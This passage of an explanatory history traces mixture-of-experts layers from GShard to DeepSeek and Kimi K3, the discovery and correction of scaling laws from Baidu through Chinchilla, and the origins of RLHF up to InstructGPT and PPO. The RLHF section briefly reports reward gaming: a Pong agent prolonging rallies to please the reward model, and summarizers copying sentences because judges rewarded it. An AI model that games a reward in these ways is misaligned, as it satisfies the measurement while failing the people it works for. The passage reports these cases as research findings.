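Google then brought experts into the transformer, where they replace the small network that processes each token after attention. *GShard* (2020) used this design in a translation model with 600 billion parameters and sent each token to two experts. The Switch Transformer, from January 2021, used only one expert per token and reached 1.6 trillion parameters. Shazeer co-authored both papers. Together, the papers demonstrated the design at scale, although neither model was a general assistant like those people use now.

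The Switch Transformer also used a simpler penalty, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives as the basis for DeepSeek's early balancing method:

L = α Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

For expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to it, and fᵢ is its share of the tokens multiplied by the number of experts. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and one active per token, perfect balance gives every expert an f of 1 and a P of 0.25, so the sum is 1. If the router sends every token to expert 1 with near certainty, f₁ is 4, P₁ is close to 1, and the sum is about 4. Back-propagation can lower the router's probabilities for the experts with high token counts, though it cannot adjust the counts directly.

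Both Google systems also capped the number of tokens an expert could process at once. Tokens over the cap skipped the layer, which kept the chips synchronized but meant that some tokens got less processing than others.

In January 2024 the French company Mistral published a paper on Mixtral, an open-weight model with eight experts per layer, two of which are active for each token. It had 47 billion parameters, of which each token used 13 billion. Mistral described the layer as similar to GShard's. Its main contribution was making a strong model of this type available for anyone to download.

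### DeepSeek's smaller experts

DeepSeek proposed a different layout the same month. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued in *DeepSeekMoE* that designs with only 8 or 16 large experts waste parameters because each expert has to handle many unrelated subjects and several experts learn the same common knowledge. The paper lists affiliations with DeepSeek and with Peking, Tsinghua and Nanjing universities.

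Dai and colleagues first split each expert into smaller ones and used more of them at a time. For example, a layer with 16 experts and 2 active becomes a layer with 64 quarter-size experts and 8 active. Parameters and computation stay the same, but the number of possible expert combinations rises from 120 to more than 4.4 billion. They also set aside one or more shared experts that process every token, so that the others don't each have to learn the basics. They credit the prototype of the shared expert to Rajbhandari and colleagues, who introduced it at Microsoft in 2022 for engineering reasons.

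In the main comparison, Dai and colleagues trained five small models on the same 100 billion tokens with the same settings. One was an ordinary "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Another used Hash Layer, a 2021 Facebook design in which a fixed rule instead of a learned router assigns each token to an expert.

| Design | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per 2,000 tokens | Loss on varied text | TriviaQA, % correct |
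|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.2 billion | 0.2 billion | 2.9 trillion | 2.060 | 4.9 |
| Hash Layer | 2.0 billion | 0.2 billion | 2.9 trillion | 1.932 | 6.5 |
| Switch | 2.0 billion | 0.2 billion | 2.9 trillion | 1.881 | 8.9 |
| GShard | 2.0 billion | 0.3 billion | 4.3 trillion | 1.867 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2.0 billion | 0.3 billion | 4.3 trillion | 1.808 | 16.6 |

The comparison with GShard is the fairest because both models had the same number of total and active parameters. GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to match DeepSeekMoE's loss of 1.808. A dense model with about as many total parameters as DeepSeekMoE reached a slightly better loss of 1.806, but used almost six times the computation. However, DeepSeek built its own versions of its rivals' designs for these comparisons, and the models were far smaller than a frontier model.

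The stronger evidence for shared experts comes from training a GShard-style model with one shared expert from the start, which improved results on most benchmarks. Using one, two or four shared experts made almost no difference. The researchers also switched off the shared expert in a finished model and used an extra ordinary expert in its place, and the loss jumped to 2.414. This is weaker evidence because that model had learned to depend on its shared expert, so the test doesn't show how well a model trained without one would do.

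DeepSeek next compared a 16-billion-parameter version of its mixture-of-experts design with its own dense 7-billion-parameter model, both trained on 2 trillion tokens. The new model used about 40 percent of the computation per token. It scored higher on TriviaQA (64.8 percent against 59.7) and about the same on many other tests. It did worse on multiple-choice exams, scoring 45.0 against 48.2 on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and trailing by more than four points on two Chinese equivalents. In a preliminary run at 145 billion parameters, the design performed about as well as DeepSeek's dense 67-billion-parameter model while using 28.5 percent of the computation.

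### DeepSeek-V3 and its balancing method

A strong balancing penalty pulls the router away from sending each token wherever the prediction will be best. DeepSeek-V2, from 2024, relaxed the balancing requirement. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, in this design, a chip that holds several experts needs a fair share of the tokens overall, even if one of its experts is busier than another.

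DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, removed most of the penalty. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the router adds a bias to each expert's score when it picks the top k. After every training step, the training program lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of each underloaded one. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not their weights, which still come from the original scores.

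Suppose four experts have scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 for a token, and k is 2. At first the token goes to experts 1 and 3. If expert 3 is overloaded, expert 2 is underloaded and each step changes a bias by 0.01, then after six steps expert 3 counts as 0.54 and expert 2 as 0.56, so the token goes to experts 1 and 2. Each one's weight is its original score divided by the sum of the two, which gives 0.64 (0.9/1.4) for expert 1 and 0.36 (0.5/1.4) for expert 2.

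Wang and colleagues, from DeepSeek and Peking University, had introduced this method in a separate paper earlier in 2024. DeepSeek reports that the method gives better performance than penalties alone and that V3 never had to drop a token. V3 still uses a very weak balancing penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text, though some descriptions wrongly claim it has none.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active, and it sends each token to eight experts plus a shared one. To save memory, it stores a much shorter compressed list for each earlier token instead of the token's keys and values, then computes the keys and values from that list. DeepSeek introduced this method in V2. During training, V3 also predicts tokens beyond the next one, an approach DeepSeek says was inspired by Gloeckle and colleagues. Most of its multiplications use 8-bit numbers, which makes them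 faster but less precise.

DeepSeek also designed V3's routing around its hardware. Its chips were in groups of eight, with links inside a group about three times as fast as those between groups, so V3 sent each token to at most four groups. DeepSeek estimates that the full training run cost $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding all earlier research and test runs. DeepSeek later built its reasoning model R1 on V3.

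### What the open-weight models of 2026 use

DeepSeek has kept most of this design. *DeepSeek-V4* describes only minor changes to the experts: a different scoring function, no limit on the number of groups a token can reach, and fixed hash routing in the first few layers. It cites the Facebook paper for hash routing, which did worst of the four mixture-of-experts designs in DeepSeek's 2024 comparison. But DeepSeek had found that learned routers were especially slow to balance in the first layer, which may explain why it uses a fixed rule there.

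The larger changes in V4 are to attention, and they reduce the computation and memory needed to process long texts. Some layers merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens and look up only a selection of the merged entries. Others merge many more tokens at a time and use all the merged entries. DeepSeek says that for a text of a million tokens, the larger V4 model uses 27 percent as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 percent as much memory for keys and values.

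The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a still larger model in July 2026. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and 896 experts per layer, of which each token uses 16. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, describes a layer much like DeepSeek's, with many small experts, two shared experts and a correction bias that affects only which experts are chosen.

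K3 also uses an idea from the chip company Nvidia. Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *LatentMoE*, shorten the list of numbers for each token before sending it to the experts. Each expert then needs less memory and computation, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on a model with this design, explains that the savings make room for more experts. K3 shortens the list from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. Halving the list could turn a layer with 448 experts and 8 active into one with 896 and 16 active, while using about the same memory and computation. Elango and colleagues found that the design beat standard ones for a given amount of computation in tests of up to 95 billion parameters.

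Mistral AI also moved to smaller experts. Its *Mistral Large 3* (2025) and *Mistral Large 4* (2026) both describe a "granular" mixture-of-experts. The word suggests the same approach as DeepSeek's fine-grained experts, but neither description credits a source. *Mistral Small 4* has 128 experts and uses four per token, whereas Mixtral had eight and used two.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
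|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Mistral | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 5.0% |

A freeCodeCamp tutorial traces the mixture-of-experts layer in Moonshot's K3 from Mistral's Mixtral through DeepSeekMoE and Nvidia's LatentMoE. Three companies in three countries therefore contributed to the layer before Moonshot added its own mechanisms for numerical stability and balanced routing. All of these designs build on Google's sparse layer.

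Much less is public about closed models. Elango and colleagues call mixture-of-experts a central component of many proprietary models as well as open ones. Google has confirmed that Gemini 1.5 used the design but has not published the number of experts or parameters, and OpenAI withheld the architecture and size of GPT-4 when it released the model in 2023. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the leading American companies adopted DeepSeek's smaller experts, found something better, or were already using them before DeepSeek published the idea.

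## Who discovered scaling laws?

Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, showed in 2017 that a neural network's error falls predictably as its training data grows. A group centred on MIT extended this finding to model size in 2019. In January 2020, OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more data. Developers who followed it built models that were too large for their training data, and DeepMind corrected the rule in 2022.

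### Learning curves from Bell Labs to Baidu

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as the number of training examples rises. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories wanted to predict the end of this curve from its beginning, because training on a large database took a lot of computation. *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) proposed a way to estimate how well a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, would eventually perform. Researchers could then drop poor candidates without training them on all the data. Developers use scaling laws for much the same purpose today.

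Meanwhile, theorists were working out what shape the learning curve should have. Haussler, Kearns and two colleagues, two of the four at Bell Labs, used methods from physics in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* and found that learning curves can follow power laws, in which every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. Theoretical work usually gave an exponent of −0.5 or −1. With an exponent of −0.5, four times as much data halves the error.

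Real tasks turned out to be much harder. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, took leading networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and trained them on larger and larger slices of a dataset, each about twice the size of the last. At each step they searched for the best model size. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics-chip time. In all four fields the error ε followed a power law in the number of training examples m:

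ε(m) = αmᵝ

The exponent β was mostly between −0.07 and −0.35, depending on the task. For next-word prediction, it was −0.066, measured on subsets of up to 40 percent of a billion-word dataset. At that rate, doubling the data lowers the loss by 4.4 percent, and halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much data.

The Baidu team also found that a better network design lowered the curve without making it steeper. Two recurrent networks with quite different structures had almost the same exponent. This made adding data and computation seem a more reliable way to improve models than new designs, which the researchers said often depend on "unreliable epiphany". The best model size also grew predictably, roughly as the 0.7 power of the amount of data, so doubling the text called for about 1.6 times as many parameters.

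### One formula for size and data

Baidu's curves gave the error as a function of data alone, and finding the right model for each amount of data required a separate search. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put size and data into a single formula. The first author was at MIT, and the others listed MIT, York University in Canada, Harvard, Tel Aviv University and a company called Neural Magic. In the notation that DeepMind later used, the core of their formula is

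L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

- E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. Text is never completely predictable, since many different words could follow "I had lunch with my".
- A/Nᵅ is the penalty for having a model of limited size. It shrinks as N grows, and α determines how fast.
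- B/Dᵝ is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. It shrinks as D grows, at a rate set by β.

Because the penalties are added together, reducing only one eventually stops helping. A huge model trained on little text still has a large data penalty.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula had an extra component for models too small to do better than guessing. They tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets. On two of these, they predicted the results of larger runs from models with up to one-sixteenth of the parameters and one-eighth of the data, with an average error of less than 5 percent. However, their largest language model had only 41 million parameters, and their largest text dataset had 100 million words.

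### OpenAI's rule for spending a budget

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied transformers over a far wider range. Their models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those tied to the vocabulary, and were trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss followed power laws in model size, data and computation. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5 percent when data and computation were not limiting. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss, which for a wide model with 6 layers was within 3 percent of that for a narrower one with 48.

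Developers could therefore concentrate on how large to make a model and how long to train it. These choices compete for the same budget, because the computation C needed for training is approximately

C = 6ND

For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Back-propagation takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27, where C is the computation used in training. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. They also recommended stopping training well before the model stopped improving.

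OpenAI and Johns Hopkins get credit for first stating scaling laws because their paper was the first of these to relate loss to model size, data and training budget together. Kaplan was the only author to list Johns Hopkins, and he also listed OpenAI. The Baidu and MIT papers are close precursors, and the MIT formula is closer than OpenAI's to the one researchers now fit. Dario Amodei, who later guided OpenAI's scaling research, was the lead author of Baidu's 2016 speech recognition paper, which Hestness and colleagues cite as an earlier example of power-law gains from data.

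Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas contradicted each other at large scale. To keep a model from overfitting, or memorizing its training text, data had to grow as C^0.54, where C is training compute. But their rule for allocating compute increased data with only about half that exponent, so it eventually predicted a lower loss than their formulas allowed for that amount of data. They expected the formulas to fail by about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. DeepMind used 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model called Gopher before the end of 2020.

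### Gopher and Chinchilla

OpenAI's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. Gopher had 280 billion, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion. Like GPT-3, all three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) re-examined the rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best model size for each compute budget in three ways. First, they found the lowest loss that any run had reached for a given amount of computation. Second, they fixed nine budgets, trained models of many sizes on each and compared the results. Third, they fitted the formula for L(N, D) to their results. The best size grew as C^0.50,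 C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively, so a developer with ten times the computation should multiply both size and data by about 3.2. This worked out to roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

They tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with as much computation as Gopher but a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much text. The penalties and losses below use constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later fitted to DeepMind's results in *Chinchilla Scaling*: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

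| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Computation (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Size penalty (A/Nᵅ) | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty (B/Dᵝ) | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
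| RACE-h, reading exams | 71.6% | 82.3% |

The approximation 6ND implies that Chinchilla used somewhat more computation than Gopher, but DeepMind's more detailed count shows that they used equal amounts. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its loss by 0.031, while its extra training text lowered it by 0.057.

The formula also shows why Chinchilla's proportions are close to ideal. On a fixed budget, making N 1 percent larger means making D about 1 percent smaller. At the best split, these two changes have equal and opposite effects on the loss, which happens when α × A/Nᵅ = β × B/Dᵝ. For Chinchilla, both sides are about 0.028. For Gopher, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.048, so 1 percent more text would have helped nearly three times as much as 1 percent more parameters. Combined with C = 6ND, the equation implies that the best N grows as C^(β/(α + β)), or C^0.51 with these constants.

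Chinchilla also beat GPT-3 and the Microsoft and Nvidia model on most tests for which DeepMind had comparable scores. Its MMLU score exceeded the 63.4 percent that a group of forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. It did worse than Gopher on only 4 of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Because it was a quarter of Gopher's size, it was also cheaper to use.

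The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because DeepMind also changed the training algorithm, the way it split text into tokens and the mix of sources. A model trained on four times as much text is also more likely to have been trained on some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale. Their hundreds of smaller runs are stronger evidence for the rule.

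### Why OpenAI's rule was wrong

DeepMind blamed how OpenAI had set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from near zero during a "warm-up" and then lower it gradually for the rest of the run. OpenAI had planned this decline for runs of about 130 billion tokens but used measurements from much earlier in those runs, which DeepMind argued made short training runs look less effective than they were. Two studies from 2024 found that other causes mattered more.

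*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) points to the embedding parameters, the numbers a language model stores for each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI didn't count them because the curves looked cleaner without them. Leaving them out makes almost no difference for a large model, but many of OpenAI's models were tiny. By Pearce and Song's approximation, a model with 1 million counted parameters has 5.7 million in total, and one with 10 million counted has 20.2 million. Between those two sizes, OpenAI's count rises tenfold while the true size rises only 3.5-fold, so the best model size seems to grow faster than it does.

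Pearce at Microsoft Research and Song at MIT tested this explanation by generating artificial training curves from DeepMind's formula. When they kept to OpenAI's range of model sizes and excluded the embeddings, the exponent for model size was 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five very small models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings.

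Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked on a larger scale, with more than 900 training runs and models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The team, from Tel Aviv University, the University of Washington and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, first reproduced OpenAI's result and then corrected one part of the method at a time. These are their results on one of two text collections:

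| Training and counting method | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also count the output layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also fit the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune settings to model size, with no decline | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The starting value of 0.84 is higher than 0.73 because OpenAI measured 0.88 directly, then lowered it to 0.73 to adjust for batch size, the amount of text the model processes in each training step.

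OpenAI did not count the computation in the output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. It therefore underestimated the models' computation by about 10 percent for the larger models and 90 percent for the smallest.

The warm-up caused a different problem because OpenAI used the same one, about 1.6 billion tokens long, for every model. On a small budget, the best run for a small model should have ended around that point or earlier, but small models needed extra text to get through the warm-up. This raised the apparent data requirement at small budgets, so the requirement seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. The rest of any larger budget therefore seemed best used on a larger model.

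Porian and colleagues reached DeepMind's exponent with a constant learning rate after the warm-up, so the learning rate decay that DeepMind emphasized was not necessary for that result. Pearce and Song's small experiments support this. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still gives the older explanation that OpenAI's result came from measurements taken early in training. Porian and colleagues' step-by-step reproduction is better evidence, although its models were much smaller than DeepMind's largest.

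### The replication attempt

DeepMind's paper contained a mistake. Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI tried to reproduce its fit of the formula without the original data. They used the position and colour of each point in a published graph to work out the model size, computation and loss for 245 training runs. They then dropped five outliers and fitted the formula to the rest.

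The published constants did not match the data. They implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget, but DeepMind had used 20. The stated uncertainty was also far too small. DeepMind gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

There were two causes. DeepMind's fitting program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop before it found the best constants. One of the lead authors confirmed this. DeepMind had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data penalty by about 13 percent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. With these problems fixed, the formula gives an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with DeepMind's other two methods. The replication therefore supported DeepMind's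 rule for building models but contradicted its published constants.

### How developers use the rule now

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) retested the rule, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that it held up under sizable perturbations. The survey also stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. That was the rule's original purpose, but developers now often have a different goal.

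The smallest of Meta's Llama 3 models had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. The same computation, 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, could have trained a 77-billion-parameter model on about 1.5 trillion tokens. With Epoch AI's constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for the larger model and 2.02 for the smaller one. But the larger model would need almost ten times as much computation to generate each token. If millions of people use the model, that extra computation can far exceed the computation used for training.

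Mixture-of-experts models complicate the rule further, since DeepMind derived it for dense models. DeepSeek's larger V4 model was trained on about 21 tokens per total parameter, similar to Chinchilla's ratio, but about 670 per active parameter, which is closer to Llama's. DeepSeek also found in 2024 that better data favours larger models with fewer tokens per parameter.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI also used a scaling law, L(C) = aCᵇ + c, to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much computation. The term c plays the same role as E.

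### Could OpenAI have corrected its own rule?

Twenty-six months passed between OpenAI's paper and DeepMind's correction. OpenAI had more than enough compute for the experiments. Porian and colleagues' main experiments each took at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a thousandth of what GPT-3 required. OpenAI's researchers also had reasons to look again. Besides the contradiction in their formulas, they had noted in their paper that Baidu found data growing faster than model size, the opposite of their own result.

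OpenAI returned to the subject in 2020, when Henighan, Kaplan and others studied scaling for text and other kinds of data. They tuned the training settings of their small models, which removed one source of error. But they kept the long warm-up and the incomplete count of computation, and their results were roughly consistent with the 0.73 exponent. The study shared people and methods with the original, which probably made those faults harder to notice. A separate team inside OpenAI, with its own code and training setup, might have found them.

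Having several independent laboratories did not guarantee a quick correction either. AI21 Labs, Microsoft, Nvidia and DeepMind all trained very large models on about as much text as GPT-3. When DeepMind corrected OpenAI's rule, it also corrected its own decision about Gopher.

No public evidence settles whether OpenAI had privately found the problem before March 2022. The GPT-4 report shows that OpenAI's forecasting was good a year later, but it omits the model's size and amount of training data, so outsiders cannot tell what ratio OpenAI used. It is also unknown whether competition with OpenAI prompted DeepMind's study.

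These corrections depended as much on publication as on the number of laboratories. DeepMind could test OpenAI's rule because OpenAI had published it with a detailed account of its methods. Epoch AI found DeepMind's mistake from a graph and from unrounded constants that DeepMind had left in the paper's source file.

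## Who developed training from human feedback?

A model can predict text well and still ignore instructions. The best-known remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published in June 2017 as a way to train simulated robots and programs that play video games. University researchers in Texas and Europe had already built programs that learned from people's judgments. OpenAI spent almost five years adapting RLHF to language, while Google, the BigScience collaboration, Anthropic and Stanford each found another way to do part of what RLHF does.

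### Programs that learn from a trainer's approval

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but some goals, such as cleaning a table well, are hard to reduce to a simple formula. One solution is to let a person supply the reward. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cobot was the first software agent to learn from both reward and punishment. It learned when to speak up in an online text-based world.

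In *TAMER* (2008), Knox and Stone at the University of Texas at Austin described a program that learned to predict its trainer's approval. A person watched the program play Tetris and sent positive or negative signals about its moves. The program built a model of these signals and made whichever move the model rated highest. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times as fast as the best programs that taught themselves. *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019) points out two other new features. TAMER allowed for the delay between a move and the trainer's reaction, and it ignored a move's later consequences on the assumption that the trainer had already considered them.

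Around 2011, researchers in Europe began asking people for comparisons instead of scores. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag published one such method, and Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues another. *APRIL* (2012), a follow-up by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, also had the program choose which comparisons to ask for. These methods worked on small problems, and the researchers had to define by hand which features of a situation could affect the reward.

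### The 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind

Christiano, Leike and colleagues acknowledged in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour's group. Their contribution was to make it work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks.

A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network, now called the reward model, learned to predict these choices. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the program to earn high scores from the reward model. The next comparisons used clips of the program's new behaviour.

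To turn choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r is the score of each clip, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

If the reward model gives clip A a score of 2.0 and clip B a score of 0.5, the formula predicts that people will choose A 82 percent of the time. As in pre-training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, here the person's choice. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.20. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes A's score down and B's score up about 4.5 times as hard as it would have pushed them the other way if the person had chosen A. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both would not change the prediction. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings predicts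 who will win in the same way.

The tests covered tasks that already had a score, which the researchers hid from the program, and new behaviours that had none.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the hidden score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Mixed |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
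| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the game |

Among the Atari games, the program never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress toward overtaking a car, while the game rewarded only overtaking one.

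The method was also cheap. People judged less than 1 percent of the program's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, and that the computation cost $25. However, the evidence was limited because each result with real human feedback came from a single training run, and the researchers themselves made the comparisons for the new behaviours.

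When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the program could learn useless behaviour that scored well with the reward model, which became a lasting problem with RLHF. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the same rally went on indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons during training helped prevent this.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is the first statement of RLHF, and OpenAI and DeepMind share the credit. It lists two authors at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, and gives no affiliation for the sixth, Tom Brown. TAMER and the European work are precursors. One could also argue that RLHF for language models begins in 2019, when OpenAI first applied the method to a large pre-trained model, in which case OpenAI would get all the credit.

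Research on TAMER continued separately. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which appeared three months later, also used deep networks. Nine people each trained a program to play the Atari game Bowling, and after 15 minutes of feedback all the programs played at least as well as their trainers. But a person had to watch the program and respond as it played, which is impractical when training takes thousands of hours.

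### The move to language

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to GPT-2. All eight authors were at OpenAI. People read four continuations of a passage and picked the best. With 5,000 such choices, the model learned to write in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. Judges preferred its text to the original model's 88 percent of the time for the positive style and 86 percent for the descriptive one.

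A language model trained only to please a reward model soon produces incoherent text that happens to score well. To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues adopted a penalty from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. For a prompt x and an answer y, the total reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer scores 2.0 and β is 0.2. If training has made the answer ten times as likely, the penalty is 0.2 × log 10, or 0.46, and the total is 1.54. If training has made it a million times as likely, the penalty is 2.76 and the total falls to −0.76. The model therefore has to stay close to ordinary text, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

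The method did less well on summaries, even with 60,000 human judgments. The models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which skipped an article's opening remarks and then copied whole sentences. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and some of the human judges apparently checked for it as a shortcut. The judges even preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people. The models had learned what the judges rewarded, which differed from what the researchers wanted. When choosing the best of four summaries, the judges agreed with the researchers only 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

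OpenAI's next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), dealt with the judges as much as with the algorithm. The researchers trained the judges, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their work. The judges then agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time on a set of two-way choices, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

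People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the original human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. The models trained with human feedback wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their success. After an adjustment for length, people still preferred summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the human-written ones about 65 percent of the time.

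Outside OpenAI, Böhm and colleagues also trained a summarizer in 2019 on a reward learned from human ratings of about 2,500 summaries. Ziegler and colleagues describe that project as concurrent with their own, which they say used more computation.

### How InstructGPT was trained

Summarizing is one task, and users want help with many. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to GPT-3 across everything that OpenAI's customers asked of it. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgments for the resulting models, called InstructGPT. Training had three steps:

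1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. **Comparisons.** For each of about 33,000 other prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
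3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answered about 31,000 prompts for which nobody had written or ranked answers. The reward model scored each answer, OpenAI subtracted the penalty for drifting from the model of step 1, and an algorithm adjusted the parameters to raise the total.

Step 3 used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that five OpenAI researchers had published for robotics and games in July 2017. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to learn as much as possible from each batch of experience without badly damaging the model. A batch gives only rough evidence of which choices were good, so a large change based on it can make the model much worse.

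PPO first estimates how much better or worse each choice turned out than expected. This is the choice's advantage, A. It then limits how much the model can gain from changing the probability of that choice. If ρ is the new probability divided by the old one, training maximizes the average of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

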